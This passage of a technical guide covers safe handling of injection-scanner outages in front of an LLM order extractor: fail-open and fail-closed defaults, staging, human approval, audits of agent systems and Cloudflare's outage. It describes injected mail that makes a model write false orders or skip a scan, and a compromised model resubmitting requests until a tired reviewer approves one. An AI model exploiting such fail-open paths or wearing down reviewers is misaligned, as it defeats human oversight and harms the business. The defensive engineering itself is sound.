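These results are a fair test of the claim that other controls remain when the scanner is down. If the only other control is in the prompt, losing the detector raises the attack success rate from 10% to 42% for one model and from 0% to 40% for the other. With task-bound limits, the rate rises to only 1.3% and 7.7%. The rows with and without a detector also differ in other small ways, so these increases aren't due purely to losing the detector. The attacks came from a fixed set, and neither model is close to the strongest available. Still, the limits worked even though the models proposed the attacker's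 action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, which suggests that the limits depend less on the model than a warning in the prompt does.

All the attacks that beat the task-bound limits came from one task, in which the model had to write a report and the injection made it write a false one. The code allowed the report because writing it was the model's job. An order extractor is open to the same kind of attack because its whole job is to write records. Limits on tools can keep it from leaking the mailbox, but they can't keep it from recording a false order for forty seals.

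The type of limit also matters. Restricting which tools the models could use still let 42% and 67% of attacks succeed. Checking the values that the models passed to those tools reduced these rates to about 10% and 21%. The wholesaler's equivalent is to check the contents of each order, and it needs a step for this before the order takes effect.

### Staging and approval

A staging table is a separate table for extracted orders that the warehouse can't see yet. During an outage, the model (without tools) extracts orders from unscanned mail and writes them there, marked "unscanned". Ordinary code then checks each order against information that the e-mail can't change. It might release an order at once if the customer exists, the delivery address is the one on file, the price is the list price and the total is below $1,000. The rest wait until the scanner has checked the original message.

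Suppose nine in ten orders meet these rules (an invented share, like the prices). In the two-hour outage, 450 orders go ahead immediately and 50 wait, which costs $5. An attacker can still create an order that looks routine, but the goods go to a real customer at the full price, and sorting this out might cost $200. The added harm is at most 0.027 × $200, or about $5. The total is about $10, excluding the cost of false alarms and of building the checks, compared with $50 for holding everything and $135 for passing everything. The advantage grows with the length of the outage, because most customers have no delay.

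The rules are reliable only if the records they depend on are accurate. If the extraction model can also update customers' addresses, an attacker can change the address in one e-mail and place a routine-looking order in the next. Changes to addresses, prices and bank details should therefore wait, regardless of how orders are handled. Barracuda similarly recommends human approval for payments and changes to vendor details, according to Mascellino's report.

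The wholesaler can also wait to hold orders until just before the harm would become permanent. If the warehouse dispatches everything at 4 p.m., a morning scanner outage needn't delay any order. The wholesaler can extract and stage all the orders, rescan the messages once the scanner is working again, and cancel suspicious orders before the lorry leaves. This works only when the model has no tools, because a model that can send mail may cause harm during extraction.

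If Guard's main classifier can't load, the service can also fall back on a list of known attack phrases, and it labels those results as coming from a weaker method. The list will catch crude attacks but miss an injection that reads like a normal order, so a "clean" result from it justifies staging an order but not shipping it.

Someone has to decide on orders that break the rules during a long outage. Aljumaily and colleagues studied human approval only in simulation, with assumed rates of error and fatigue. Requiring approval for the most severe actions added no protection, because the task-bound limits had already blocked them. Requiring it for less severe actions after the model had read untrusted text reduced the average harm from a fully compromised model by 62%, with about 0.6 approval requests per ordinary task. The wholesaler could similarly require approval for scanned orders above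 $1,000 and unscanned orders above $200.

In the simulation, this benefit shrank as the software lost track of more of the actions that followed untrusted text, and disappeared when it tracked none of them. The "unscanned" mark must therefore stay with the order from the gate to the approval screen. If the mark is only in the gate's log, the person approving the order can't see it, and the software will apply the normal $1,000 limit.

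Approval also did badly as the only protection. A compromised model could keep submitting requests until a tired reviewer approved one, and in the simulation it always obtained at least one severe action this way. Refusing everything after the first request reduced the success rate to 17%. An attacker who e-mails orders can similarly send the same false order many times during an outage. The wholesaler can limit how many unscanned orders from one customer reach the reviewer and leave the rest in the staging table until the scanner works again.

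## Writing the gate so that an error is not read as a verdict

A default takes effect only if the code notices that it has no verdict. Suppose the wholesaler has decided to hold unscanned mail at its injection gate, and a programmer writes the gate like this:

```
score = ask_scanner(message) or 0
if score > 0.5:
    hold(message)
else:
    extract(message)
```

If the scanner doesn't respond, `ask_scanner` returns nothing. Comparing nothing with 0.5 might crash the program, so the programmer added `or 0`, which replaces a missing score with zero. But zero is also the score of a perfectly harmless message, so the gate fails open and sends unscanned mail to the extraction model, even though the wholesaler chose to fail closed.

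The same thing can happen without `or 0`. Some calculations, such as dividing zero by zero, can produce the special value "not a number". In most programming languages, the test `score > 0.5` is false for that value, so the gate again extracts the message.

### A result with three values

The remedy is to give a missing verdict its own value, which no threshold can match. The result of a scan is then clean, harmful, or no verdict with a reason. One function turns whatever the scanner returns into one of these:

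```
function scan(message):
    reply = ask_scanner(message, time_limit = 5 seconds)

    if the request timed out:    return NoVerdict("late answer")
    if the request failed:       return NoVerdict("no answer")
    if the format is wrong:      return NoVerdict("unusable answer")

    if reply.label == "harmful": return Harmful
    if reply.label == "clean":
        if the scanner read the whole message: return Clean
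        return NoVerdict("partly inspected")

    return NoVerdict("unusable answer")
```

The scanner can return "harmful" after finding an injection on the first page, but it can return "clean" only after reading everything. The last line covers anything the programmer didn't foresee. This code implements Saltzer and Schroeder's permission rule.

A second function chooses the action, and it is the only place in the program that contains the defaults:

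```
function decide(gate, result):
    SPAM gate:
        Clean                       -> accept
        Harmful                     -> reject
        NoVerdict, outage           -> defer
        NoVerdict, message at fault -> hold for a person

    INJECTION gate:
        Clean                       -> extract
        Harmful                     -> hold for a person
        NoVerdict, outage           -> hold and rescan
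        NoVerdict, message at fault -> hold for a person
```

Before calling `decide`, the gate retries the scan and sends its probe, then adds the likely cause to the reason. The actions are specific to the wholesaler. A company whose staff check every extracted field might replace "hold and rescan" with "extract". That default would fail open, but deliberately, and an auditor could find it by reading a few lines.

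### Covering every kind of error

PolicyGuard, a filter for the prompts that programmers send to AI coding assistants, comes close to a complete list of errors. It asks a language model to look for passwords, customer data and injections, and to reply with "allow", "block" or "review" in JSON, a standard text format for data. Park, Kim and Shim (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, name four conditions that block the prompt:

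- The model doesn't answer in time (ten seconds by default).
- The reply isn't valid JSON or contains no recognized decision.
- The request fails because of a network fault, a rejected login or an unavailable service.
- The reply contains a decision that the program doesn't recognize.

They justify all four by saying that a missed secret exposes data irreversibly, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer". Given those consequences, blocking every time makes sense. The wholesaler can copy the list, but it needs to add partial inspection and choose its own action at each gate.

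The second condition is hard to enforce. In the main test, 93 of the 927 replies weren't valid JSON. PolicyGuard's stated design was to block those prompts, but the test used a fallback parser to recover the model's decisions. The reported false-positive rate of 3% depends on that parser. If invalid replies were equally common for harmless and harmful prompts, blocking them all would have raised the rate to about 13%.

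That gives programmers a strong reason to write a forgiving parser, but such a parser can easily turn an error into a verdict. For instance, a parser that searches the reply for the word "clean" will find it in "I cannot confirm that this message is clean". A safer compromise is to let the fallback parser recover "harmful" but never "clean". Changing the model is another option, since two of the other models that Park and colleagues tested always returned valid JSON, although both caught fewer of the harmful prompts.

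PolicyGuard's mapping gives the same answer, "block", for a prompt that contains a password and for a prompt it couldn't check. A mail gate shouldn't copy this. Suppose the wholesaler's mail server automatically blocks any sender whose message the scanner classifies as harmful. If the gate recorded errors as "harmful", a one-hour outage could block the senders of 250 messages, nearly all of them customers. The gate can hold a message it couldn't check without recording it as harmful.

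PolicyGuard's "review" answer is also different from a missing verdict, because the model is supposed to give that answer when it has read the prompt but needs more context to judge it. A mail scanner that can answer "unsure" needs a fourth value, because scanning again won't supply the missing context.

### Fail-open handling in 40 agent systems

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) looked for mistakes of this kind in 40 popular open-source agent systems, which total 13.4 million lines of code. Most of them write software, browse the web or do research, rather than screen mail. The study covers 496 call sites, places where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. An injection gate that uses a language model as its scanner also has such a call site.

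Missing checks are hard to find because they leave no trace in the code, and someone who reads the code first may not think of them. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents:

1. One agent read the code and described what the call was for, leaving out how the program checked it.
2. Another saw only that description and listed the rules the program should enforce.
3. Another saw only the code and listed the rules it did enforce.
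4. The last agent compared the two lists.

Three authors checked the agents' work, reviewing all of it for most steps and a sample for the largest ones. They made 17,428 judgements in total. Which rules a program should enforce is still partly a matter of opinion, and according to the paper, other analysts might choose slightly different ones.

The agents found gaps in 1,697 of the 2,699 expected rules (63%). In 146 of those gaps, spread across 30 of the 40 systems, the program failed open by substituting a default or treating the failure as a normal result when it should have rejected an invalid reply. Fail-open handling accounted for 57 of the 130 "conflicting" verdicts (44%), in which the code permits exactly what the rule forbids.

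At 82% of these programs' call sites, the code had checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of call sites met all the expected rules. After the call, the most common mechanisms were extracting the usable part of a reply (557 cases) and handling errors or retrying (479). Checks that a value was on an approved list or within a range appeared only 114 times. An auditor who finds an error handler therefore also has to check what it returns.

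The evidence that these gaps cause harm is much weaker. Each gap was traced by hand to see whether an attacker or a mistaken model could use it to do damage, and only 23 of the 146 fail-open cases were technically exploitable. Adding the missing check wouldn't have completely stopped the attack in any of those 23 cases, and would have made it harder in only one. In the other 22, the attack didn't depend on the missing check.

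By contrast, the study found 138 cases in which a program ran an action without checking that it was one of the available options. The check would have stopped or limited an attack in 23 of these cases. A wholesaler with time for only one improvement might therefore do better to check the prices and addresses in extracted orders than to perfect its error handling.

That comparison has limits for a mail gate. The figure of one is probably too low as a guide to what happens in an outage, because the study counted bad values that came from an attacker's text or a model's mistake, but not from a service that was down, which is the main danger here. The study also excluded defects that appear only when a user changes the default settings, and safety checks are often optional. The figure of 146 is too high as a count of gates that let something dangerous through, because the category includes some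 harmless defaults. For example, a system called JARVIS makes no tool call unless the model replies "yes", so a garbled reply results in no call.

### Errors that become approvals

An optional safety check in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding assistant, shows how a fail-closed default can disappear. Before the assistant uses a tool, the check prompts a language model to judge whether the action complies with a security policy. The model must return "allow", "deny" or "ask the user".

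In the version that Weng and colleagues examined, five of the function's six return paths allowed the action. The function returned "allow" if the request failed, if the reply was empty or if the program couldn't parse it. It could deny the action only when the program could parse the reply. If a tool had no policy, the function still asked the model to judge the action against an empty policy.

Two guards later in the program would block the action if a checker reported an error. But neither guard receives an error, because the function has already turned it into an ordinary "allow". A reviewer who read only the guards would reasonably conclude that the system fails closed.

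The function should instead have passed the failure on and left the choice to the guards. In the wholesaler's program, every function that handles a scan should likewise pass `NoVerdict` along unchanged until it reaches `decide`. Mail filter settings can hide an outage in the same way, when one filter accepts mail on behalf of another that has crashed.

STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, has a smaller version of the problem. It asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests "Yes." or "No." with a reason. The code rejects the topic if the reply begins with "No" and approves it otherwise. It therefore approves the topic if the model replies "no" in lower case or "I can't help with that," and rejects it if the model replies "Nothing wrong with this topic."

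However, if the request to the model fails with an error, STORM rejects the topic. The same function fails closed when the model is unreachable but fails open when the model gives an odd answer, so an administrator who tested it by disconnecting the model would see it fail only in the safe way.

The programmer could fix this by counting only "yes" (ignoring case and punctuation) as approval and only a clear "no" as rejection, and treating everything else as no verdict. Searching a model's free text for a sign of its meaning is risky in general. Codewhale, a coding agent in the same study, runs part of a reply as Python code if it finds a certain marker anywhere in the text. In one test, the model refused a request and mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of that explanation as code.

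### A score of zero at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which screens traffic for other companies' websites, gives each request a bot score that its customers use in rules to block automated traffic. According to its documentation, scores run from 1 (almost certainly automated) to 99 (almost certainly from a person), and a score of 0 means "not computed".

On 18 November 2025, the scoring software failed across Cloudflare's network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the failure to a change in database permissions. The change made a query return duplicate rows, which went into a file listing the traits that the scoring model uses. The software normally used about 60 traits and had a limit of 200, which the new file exceeded.

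Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy, the software that handles each request, to a new one. The two versions failed differently:

- The new version crashed when it read the file. Visitors got error pages on any site whose traffic depended on the scoring software.
- The old version reported no error but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors, while customers who didn't use the score noticed nothing.

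A score of zero was documented as a missing score, but it is lower than the score of the most obvious bot. A sample rule in Cloudflare's *Custom rules* blocks login requests with a score below 30, including zero. The built-in settings on the same page cover scores of 1 and of 2 to 29, so going by those ranges, they would let a zero through. Two customers who both meant to block likely bots could therefore have had opposite results from the same failure.

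The only safe substitute for a missing score is something that isn't a score. The effect of a zero depends on the direction of the scale. At Cloudflare a low score means danger, so a zero blocked people. The wholesaler's scanner gives dangerous messages high scores, so a zero would let injections through. A middle score such as mails.ai's 0.5 is no safer, because its effect depends on a threshold that someone else chooses and may later change.

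Even a customer who wrote a special rule for zero couldn't have told from the number why the score was missing. Cloudflare's *Bot Management skips* explains that Cloudflare doesn't score some requests, such as those to its own internal addresses, because it considers scoring them unnecessary. A zero can mean either that the software skipped a request on purpose or that it broke, so `NoVerdict` needs to include a reason.

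The outage also made Cloudflare's e-mail filter less accurate at detecting spam, because the filter lost access to a source of data on the reputation of internet addresses. Mail continued to arrive, and Prince reports no critical effect on customers. But a filter in that state still returns "clean" for each message it passes, on less evidence. If the wholesaler's scanner depends on an outside source like this, it should report when the source is missing, so that the gate can treat the message as partly inspected.

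### Cloudflare's later changes

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Staff had switched off a test rule, and a later step in the program tried to read that rule's results, which didn't exist. The error affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) points out that a language with a strong type system, in which the compiler checks what kind of value each variable can hold, prevents this mistake. The error didn't occur in the new proxy, which is written in Rust.

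However, the crash in November was in the Rust code. The function that read the file returned either a value or an error, and Rust makes the programmer deal with both. The programmer had called `unwrap`, which takes the value if there is one and crashes the program if there isn't. A compiler can likewise make the wholesaler's programmer write something for `NoVerdict`, but it can't ensure that they choose well. Cloudflare has since banned `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts.

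After the December outage, Cloudflare also planned to respond to a bad file by using a version known to work or by letting traffic through "without scoring". Two weeks later, its *Code Orange* (2025) suggested letting traffic through "with a passable classification", which is another substitute verdict. That would stop customers from blocking real visitors, but customers who would rather block unscored traffic couldn't identify it unless Cloudflare marked those requests in some other way. Cloudflare also said that some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed, but customers can make that choice in their own rules only if they can see that a score is missing.

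By spring 2026, Cloudflare had finished this work. Its software now keeps using the last working file if it can't read a new one, which the company calls "fail stale". The bot-scoring software fails open only if no old file is available. The wholesaler's scanner could do the same when an update to its detection rules doesn't load. The older rules may miss the newest attacks, but they still produce a real verdict on each message. Falling back to older rules might also have helped the Exchange servers that stopped on 1 January 2022, but it doesn't help when the scanner itself is down.

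### Routes that nobody screens

A fail-open or fail-closed default applies only when a scan fails. If a message reaches the model by a route with no scanner, no scan can fail, and the gate never runs.

The wholesaler might easily create such a route. Its scanner covers the orders inbox, but a clerk may upload an e-mail that a customer sent to the clerk's own address, or an engineer may import a month of old orders in one batch. The upload and import features both work as intended and produce no errors.

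Weng and colleagues found 101 gaps in 28 systems where a check covered the main path through the program but missed another. For example, an earlier fix to GPT Researcher, which writes reports from web pages, was meant to stop text in a report from running as a program in the user's browser. It cleaned the text in two of the places that display it but missed the chat panel. When the researchers hid a script in a table, it ran in all five attempts. Of the 101 gaps, 30 were exploitable, and in 23 of those the missing check would have limited the attack. This suggests that an auditor should spend more time looking for other routes to the model than reading the error handling on the main one.

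The best protection is to make it impossible to bypass the scanner. The wholesaler can have the extraction model read from a single queue and allow only the gate to write to it. A clerk's upload then has to go through the scanner. Weng and colleagues call a rule like this "capability-bound", meaning that the program lacks the means to break it. Only a quarter of the rules they thought needed this protection had it.

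This kind of queue also protects against code that ignores the verdict. In a test of Skyvern, a tool that operates web browsers, the policy check refused a click every time, but the code that carried out the clicks never read the refusal. If the gate queues a message only after a "clean" result or a deliberate choice by `decide`, ignoring the verdict means no mail arrives, and someone will notice.

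### Scans that the model can skip

An AI agent that manages a mailbox may have the scanner as one of its tools, with an instruction to scan every message before reading it. The scan then happens only if the model calls the tool. If it doesn't, the scanner receives no request, so there is no timeout or error to trigger the fail-open or fail-closed default.

An attack may also make the model skip the scan. For example, an injection in one message could claim that an administrator has already scanned the rest. Weng and colleagues class an instruction like the one to scan as "prompt-only", because the program asks the model to follow it but never checks. Such a rule fails if the model makes a mistake or injected text persuades it to do something else. They found 43 gaps, in 12 systems, where the program should have checked a rule in code but only stated it in the prompt. Of these, 14 were exploitable,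 although the missing check would have stopped or limited the attack in only two.

Ordinary code should therefore call the scanner before the model receives any of the message. The wholesaler's extraction model has no tools, so its program already has to do this, but a general-purpose assistant connected to the same inbox may not work this way. Even if the assistant always requests a scan, when it opens the message first it has already read the injection by the time the scanner returns "harmful".

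## Testing the default and clearing held mail

The code that handles a missing verdict may not run for months, so a mistake in it can stay hidden until the first real outage. Reading the settings is a poor substitute for a test. DefenseClaw, Cisco's inspection tool for AI agents, has an old `fail_mode` setting for each agent, kept for earlier installations. It defaults to "closed", but the scripts that allow or block actions never read it. An administrator who checked only that setting would believe that the tool fails closed, when the setting the scripts use defaults to "open". The wholesaler should therefore cause each kind of failure on purpose and follow a message through it.

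### Four failures to cause

The tester needs harmful messages that a working screener is certain to catch. Spam filters have a standard one. The Generic Test for Unsolicited Bulk Email, or GTUBE, is a 68-byte string that Apache SpamAssassin's *The GTUBE* compares to the EICAR file for testing virus scanners:

```
XJS*C4JDBQADN1.NSBN3*2IDNEN*GTUBE-STANDARD-ANTI-UBE-TEST-EMAIL*C.34X
```

The GTUBE string has to appear in the message body on one line, without spaces. SpamAssassin gives it 1,000 points by default, far above any sensible threshold. Other filters react only if their developers included a rule for it. Because a single rule detects the string, catching it shows that a filter is running but not how well it catches real spam. Anyone who sends test instructions by e-mail should leave the string out. For the injection scanner, the wholesaler can use the harmful probe it already keeps.

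While both screeners work, the spam gate should reject GTUBE with a 5xx code and the injection gate should hold the probe as harmful. The tester then causes four failures at each gate, one at a time. During the first three, the tester sends an ordinary order and the harmful test message. For the orders inbox, the results should be:

| Failure | Spam gate | Injection gate | Reason and cause in the log |
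|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the screener | Defers both messages | Holds both for rescanning | "no answer", outage |
| Delay its replies past the time limit | Defers both | Holds both for rescanning | "late answer", outage |
| Replace its replies with an empty object or a score of 7 | Defers both | Holds both for rescanning | "unusable answer", outage |
| Send one message over the screener's size limit | Holds that message for a person and accepts other mail | Holds that message for a person and extracts other mail | "partly inspected", message at fault |

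At the injection gate, the log entry for the first test might look like this (the format is invented):

```
gate=injection message=<id> result=no_verdict reason="no answer"
cause=outage action=hold_and_rescan
```

At a Postfix spam gate, the log entry to look for contains "milter-reject" and "4.7.1 Service unavailable - try again later". Dampf (2024), in *Upgrade from 2.84 to 3.3 results in 4.7.1 Service unavailable*, posted such a line and took it for a rejection, but the 4 at the start of the code means the server deferred the message. The line doesn't show whether the filter was down or had asked for a deferral, so the tester should also check that the filter's own log stops at the same moment.

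A log entry also shows only the program's decision, so the tester should check the database to make sure it contains no orders from test messages.

Each test can give a false pass. If the spam gate has a classifier behind a milter, stopping the milter doesn't test what happens when the classifier stops, so the tester has to stop each separately. In the delay test, the filter has to pause for longer than the real time limit. Taler lists Postfix's three limits for a filter as 30, 30 and 300 seconds, so a filter that pauses for a minute may only slow the mail down.

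A malformed reply needs its own test because software can treat it differently from an unreachable service. One configuration that Cisco recommends for strict production use blocks an action after a malformed reply but allows it when the inspection service is down.

The oversized message has to fit within the mail server's own limit, or it will never reach the screener. At the injection gate, the probe should go at the very end of the message, where a gate that reads only the start would miss it. For example, Envoy's *External Authorization*, the documentation for a proxy that asks another service to approve web requests, includes a sample configuration that sends at most the first 1,024 bytes of a request.

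A fifth test, which takes little effort, is to damage a copy of the scanner's rules file and confirm that the scanner refuses to start or keeps using its last working rules. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug*, a post from August 2026, describes a program that checks code before developers save it to a shared repository. According to the post, an invalid pattern in the settings of an earlier version would have switched off some checks without stopping anything.

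Finally, the tester restarts the screener and waits for the test messages to come back. The ordinary order should go through, and the harmful one should get the verdict it would have had before the outage. Only this step shows whether the scanner checks held mail before release. A ten-minute test at the injection gate holds about 42 real messages, which the scanner clears in about seven minutes.

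### What to count

The wholesaler needs four measures at the injection gate. The alert levels below are starting points that it should adjust after a few weeks of normal mail.

| Measure | When to alert someone |
|---|---|
| Messages passed unscanned | At the first one |
| Messages held | Above 60, about a quarter of an hour's mail |
| Age of the oldest held message | 30 minutes if it is waiting for a rescan, two hours if it is waiting for a person |
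| Errors by kind | When one kind reaches several times its usual daily count |

Message age is the most useful measure of a queue. Amazon's *Avoiding insurmountable queue backlogs* recommends it because it quickly shows that a system has fallen behind. Counting messages that have run out of retries also helps, but often reveals the problem too late. AWS's *REL05-BP04 Fail fast and limit queues* lists failing to measure message age as a common mistake.

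The two ages in the table should be separate. Otherwise, a password-protected order form that waits two hours for a clerk would keep the alarm on and hide the fact that a scanner stopped ten minutes ago. Amazon solved a similar problem in its service for connected devices by timing first delivery attempts separately from retries.

Mail deferred at the spam gate waits on other companies' servers, so the wholesaler can't see its age. The wholesaler can still count the deferred messages that those servers haven't tried to send again.

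Errors and items let through unscanned also need separate counters, because an error count doesn't show whether the gate then blocked the item or let it through. Envoy separately counts errors, requests it let through after an error, and requests it never checked because someone had disabled the filter. Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines, has a counter just for checks that failed open, listed in Cloudera's *apiserver_admission_webhook_fail_open_count metric*.

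### Why a silent fail-open needs its own alarm

A gate that fails closed eventually draws complaints. One that fails open leaves no queue and delays no orders, so a monitor that only checks whether mail is moving will show a healthy system. In the comments on the Exchange failure of January 2022, an administrator told Microsoft that the company's mail-flow monitoring had raised no alert while its malware filter was off. Another found that a server's scanning engine had a version number starting with 160319, which in the same date format is 19 March 2016, almost six years earlier. Taler mentions an operator who discovers after six months that a filter for signing mail never signed anything.

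The harmful probe detects this faster than waiting for the scanner to catch a real injection or raise a false alarm. The wholesaler's gate receives 0.6 injections a day, so a scanner that catches 54% of them finds about one every three days. Even a working scanner would go a whole week without a catch about 10% of the time. False alarms are more frequent. If the scanner flags 1% of harmless mail, that is about 60 messages a day, so two daytime hours without any would be suspicious.

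A scanner should also write a record when it finds nothing. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* requires "0 findings" rather than silence. If the mail server accepts 6,000 messages in a day and the injection gate has 5,940 records, 60 messages took another route or vanished. Without such a count, the gap can go unnoticed. API7 documents a gateway for AI services whose content checks don't cover uploaded files. The usage records for those files have empty fields where check results would be, even if the administrator has attached a check that fails closed.

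The alert must not go by e-mail to an inbox behind the failed gate. Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes a similar problem in Kubernetes. Gatekeeper checks proposed changes to a group of machines and runs on those machines. If someone deletes all of them, Gatekeeper stops, and a fail-closed setting then blocks the request to add a new machine that it could run on. An administrator then has to remove the check by hand.

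### How long a backlog takes to clear

Suppose mail arrives at a messages an hour, the scanner can handle s an hour, and an outage lasts T hours. The gate then holds aT messages. New mail keeps arriving after the scanner returns, so only the spare capacity, s − a, reduces the backlog, and clearing it takes

aT / (s − a)

hours. At the wholesaler, 250 messages an hour reach the scanner and a two-hour outage holds 500. With a capacity of 600 an hour, the backlog clears in 500/350 hours, or about 86 minutes. Amazon's rule of thumb, that recovering from a one-hour outage takes another hour at double the usual capacity, is the case where s = 2a.

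To clear a backlog within R hours, the scanner needs a capacity of a(1 + T/R) messages an hour. The wholesaler would need a capacity of 1,250 messages an hour to clear the backlog from the same outage in 30 minutes. The extraction model and the database would also have to handle that rate.

The recovery period raises the estimated cost of holding mail from $50 to about $86. About 857 messages arrive during the outage and the 86 minutes after it, and they wait an hour on average, at $0.10 per message per hour. Holding still costs less than the $135 of added harm from passing the mail. But the false-alarm rate below which holding is cheaper falls from 8.5% to about 5%.

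Spare capacity has to be calculated from the busiest hours, because mail doesn't arrive evenly. If three quarters of the day's 6,000 messages come between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., about 560 arrive each hour and the scanner has almost no spare capacity. After an outage from 9 to 11, about 1,125 messages are waiting. Working in order of arrival, the scanner finishes those by about 12:50 p.m., but new mail has queued behind them, and the queue doesn't empty until about 6:45 p.m. Orders that arrive after about 2:20 p.m. miss the 4 p.m. lorry.

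Amazon found that customers facing a backlog prefer their newest data first, and it sometimes moves old messages to a separate queue. For a wholesaler, new orders would then go through at once, but the 500 held ones would take 86 minutes to clear instead of 50 if orders arrive at a steady rate. A customer's correction could also get through before her original order, so each customer's messages should stay in sequence.

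### When the gate needs staff

At a minute per message, one person needs over eight hours to review 500 messages. If the scanner is still down, 250 more arrive every hour, and it takes five people to keep up. Manual review can't replace scanning capacity, but extra capacity doesn't help in two situations.

The first is a message that the scanner can't judge or has flagged. The wholesaler has about six message-specific errors a day and, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 60 false alarms. Someone therefore needs to spend a little over an hour a day on held mail even when nothing is broken.

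The other is a long outage. If the gate scans held messages in order of arrival, the message that arrived just as the scanner failed waits longest, for the full length of the outage. A faster scanner shortens the recovery but not that wait. If customers will tolerate a four-hour wait and the scanner is down for six, people or a different rule must take over after four. With the staging rules, ordinary code can release nine orders in ten, leaving 25 an hour that one clerk can handle in less than 30 minutes.

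A fail-closed gate therefore needs spare capacity for outages shorter than the longest acceptable delay, and staff for longer ones. It always needs some staff for messages that never get a usable verdict.

### Repair after failing open

If a gate has passed unscanned mail, the first step is to scan it now. Gatekeeper likewise lets changes through by default when its check is unreachable, and a later audit is supposed to highlight those that break the rules.

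The next step is to withdraw what the scan catches. Microsoft's *Zero-hour auto purge* describes a feature that removes harmful messages from Microsoft 365 mailboxes after delivery. Microsoft built it mainly for threats that its filters learn to recognize later, but it also shows the limits of withdrawal after an outage:

- It searches only the last 48 hours of delivered mail. If a filter fails at 6 p.m. on Friday and someone repairs it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the first 15 hours of mail are out of reach.
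- It acts on malware and phishing whether or not the user has read the message, but on spam only if the message is unread.
- It doesn't cover mailboxes on a company's own servers.
- Allowlists can override it.

Users get no notice when zero-hour auto purge (ZAP) moves a message, and the mailbox audit log doesn't record the move as a system action, so investigators have to check Microsoft's separate reports. Removal can also fail, and Microsoft added an alert for messages that an administrator must remove by hand, according to a notice reposted as PUPUWEB's *Updates to the Zero-hour auto purge (ZAP) alerts*.

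Withdrawing an e-mail doesn't undo what the extraction model has already written to the database. Deleting the message leaves any false order in place and removes the evidence. Each extracted record should include the message's identifier, its scan status and the version of the scanner's rules. A record that replaces an earlier value, such as a delivery address, should also keep the old one. When a rescan finds an injection, the wholesaler can find every row that came from that message, restore the earlier values and look for shipments that used the false ones. Without the identifier, someone would have to compare about 500 e-mails with the database.

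Most rescans will find nothing. In the two-hour example, the scanner would have caught 0.027 injections on average, so about one rescan in 37 would find one. Rescanning is automatic and cheap, and it prevents most of the $135 of expected harm if it finishes before the orders ship. The scanner should therefore start with the orders that are about to ship.

### Whether people switch strict gates off

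The main practical argument against failing closed is that people will disable a safeguard that gets in their way. Unratified (2026) makes this argument in a March post about Parry, which scans the files and commands of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for injections. One of Parry's six layers of checks uses a machine-learning model in a separate process. When that process isn't running, developers have to confirm every action, dozens of times per session. According to the post, they then disable the whole scanner and lose the five layers that still worked.

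This is one practitioner's report. It cites older research on usable security but doesn't count how many developers disabled Parry. cdot65's *Design Decisions* takes the argument further. It documents another scanning hook, which allows everything after any error, even a missing settings file, on the grounds that scanning is "a guardrail, not a gate". It also gives no data to support this design opinion.

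The Exchange failure is better evidence, because administrators did switch off protection. Besides Wesselius, SABBIRRUBAYAT (2021) told others to disable the filter "just for now" in *Exchange Server Mail Stuck on Queue due to Microsoft Bug 01/01/2022*. An administrator who had disabled it warned in the same thread that malware definitions stop updating while scanning is off. One person commenting on Microsoft's post asked whether scanning had to be turned back on separately, since the repair script didn't seem to do it. Another turned the filter back on after the repair, saw messages stick for 15 minutes, and disabled it again. These comments show that some administrators turned off scanning and that it can stay off after the outage, but they don't show how common this is.

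The best numbers come from a different kind of gate, a scanner that blocks code that seems to contain passwords or keys. *Why secret detection tools are not enough* (Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2022) reports on its use at a software company, where developers bypassed 51.4% of about 142,000 warnings over a year. In a survey of 113 developers who had recently bypassed a warning, half blamed the tool for a false alarm or for flagging something already in the code, but 41 of the 113 (36%) said the secret was real.

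These developers were overriding verdicts from a working scanner, so the 51.4% is not an estimate of what happens in an outage. The pressure to override could well be greater in an outage, because nearly every message the gate holds is harmless, but a held e-mail doesn't interrupt anyone the way Parry's prompts do. At the wholesaler, the pressure would come from customers and managers after a few hours.

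Rahman and colleagues also found that 86% of the bypasses applied only once, although a permanent option was available. The company ran later scans to catch secrets that developers had let through. This modestly supports offering a limited bypass and checking afterwards what it let through.

### A written override with an expiry time

The wholesaler can prepare such a way around in advance. An override is a short written record that the gate reads before it applies its default:

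```
gate:     injection
action:   extract to staging, no tools
reason:   scanner down since 09:05
owner:    (name and telephone number)
starts:   13:05
expires:  17:05
```

The named owner decides whether to use the override and answers for the result. After the expiry time, the gate automatically returns to its default, and an extension needs a new entry. If the override's record is missing, unreadable or out of date, the gate ignores the override. Every message that passes under the override is marked in its log entry and database record so that the scanner can check it later. An override should also be narrow. This one lets the model fill the staging table but doesn't release orders to the warehouse.

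Unratified's solution has some of these features. When the machine-learning layer is down, a small program around Parry warns the developer once per session and then allows actions. A developer can also disable the scanner for one session at a time. Cisco similarly offers a single-session setting and advises against leaving it on.

Unratified's program also shows why an override needs testing. It discards Parry's error messages and ignores its exit code. If Parry crashes and prints nothing, the program finds no mention of the machine-learning layer, prints nothing and reports success. The developer gets no warning that all six layers are not running. Stopping the whole scanner, the first of the four tests, would quickly expose this.

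The wholesaler should test its override by letting it expire while the scanner is still stopped. The next message should then go into the hold queue. The owner also needs a deputy, since the next outage could fall on New Year's Day.
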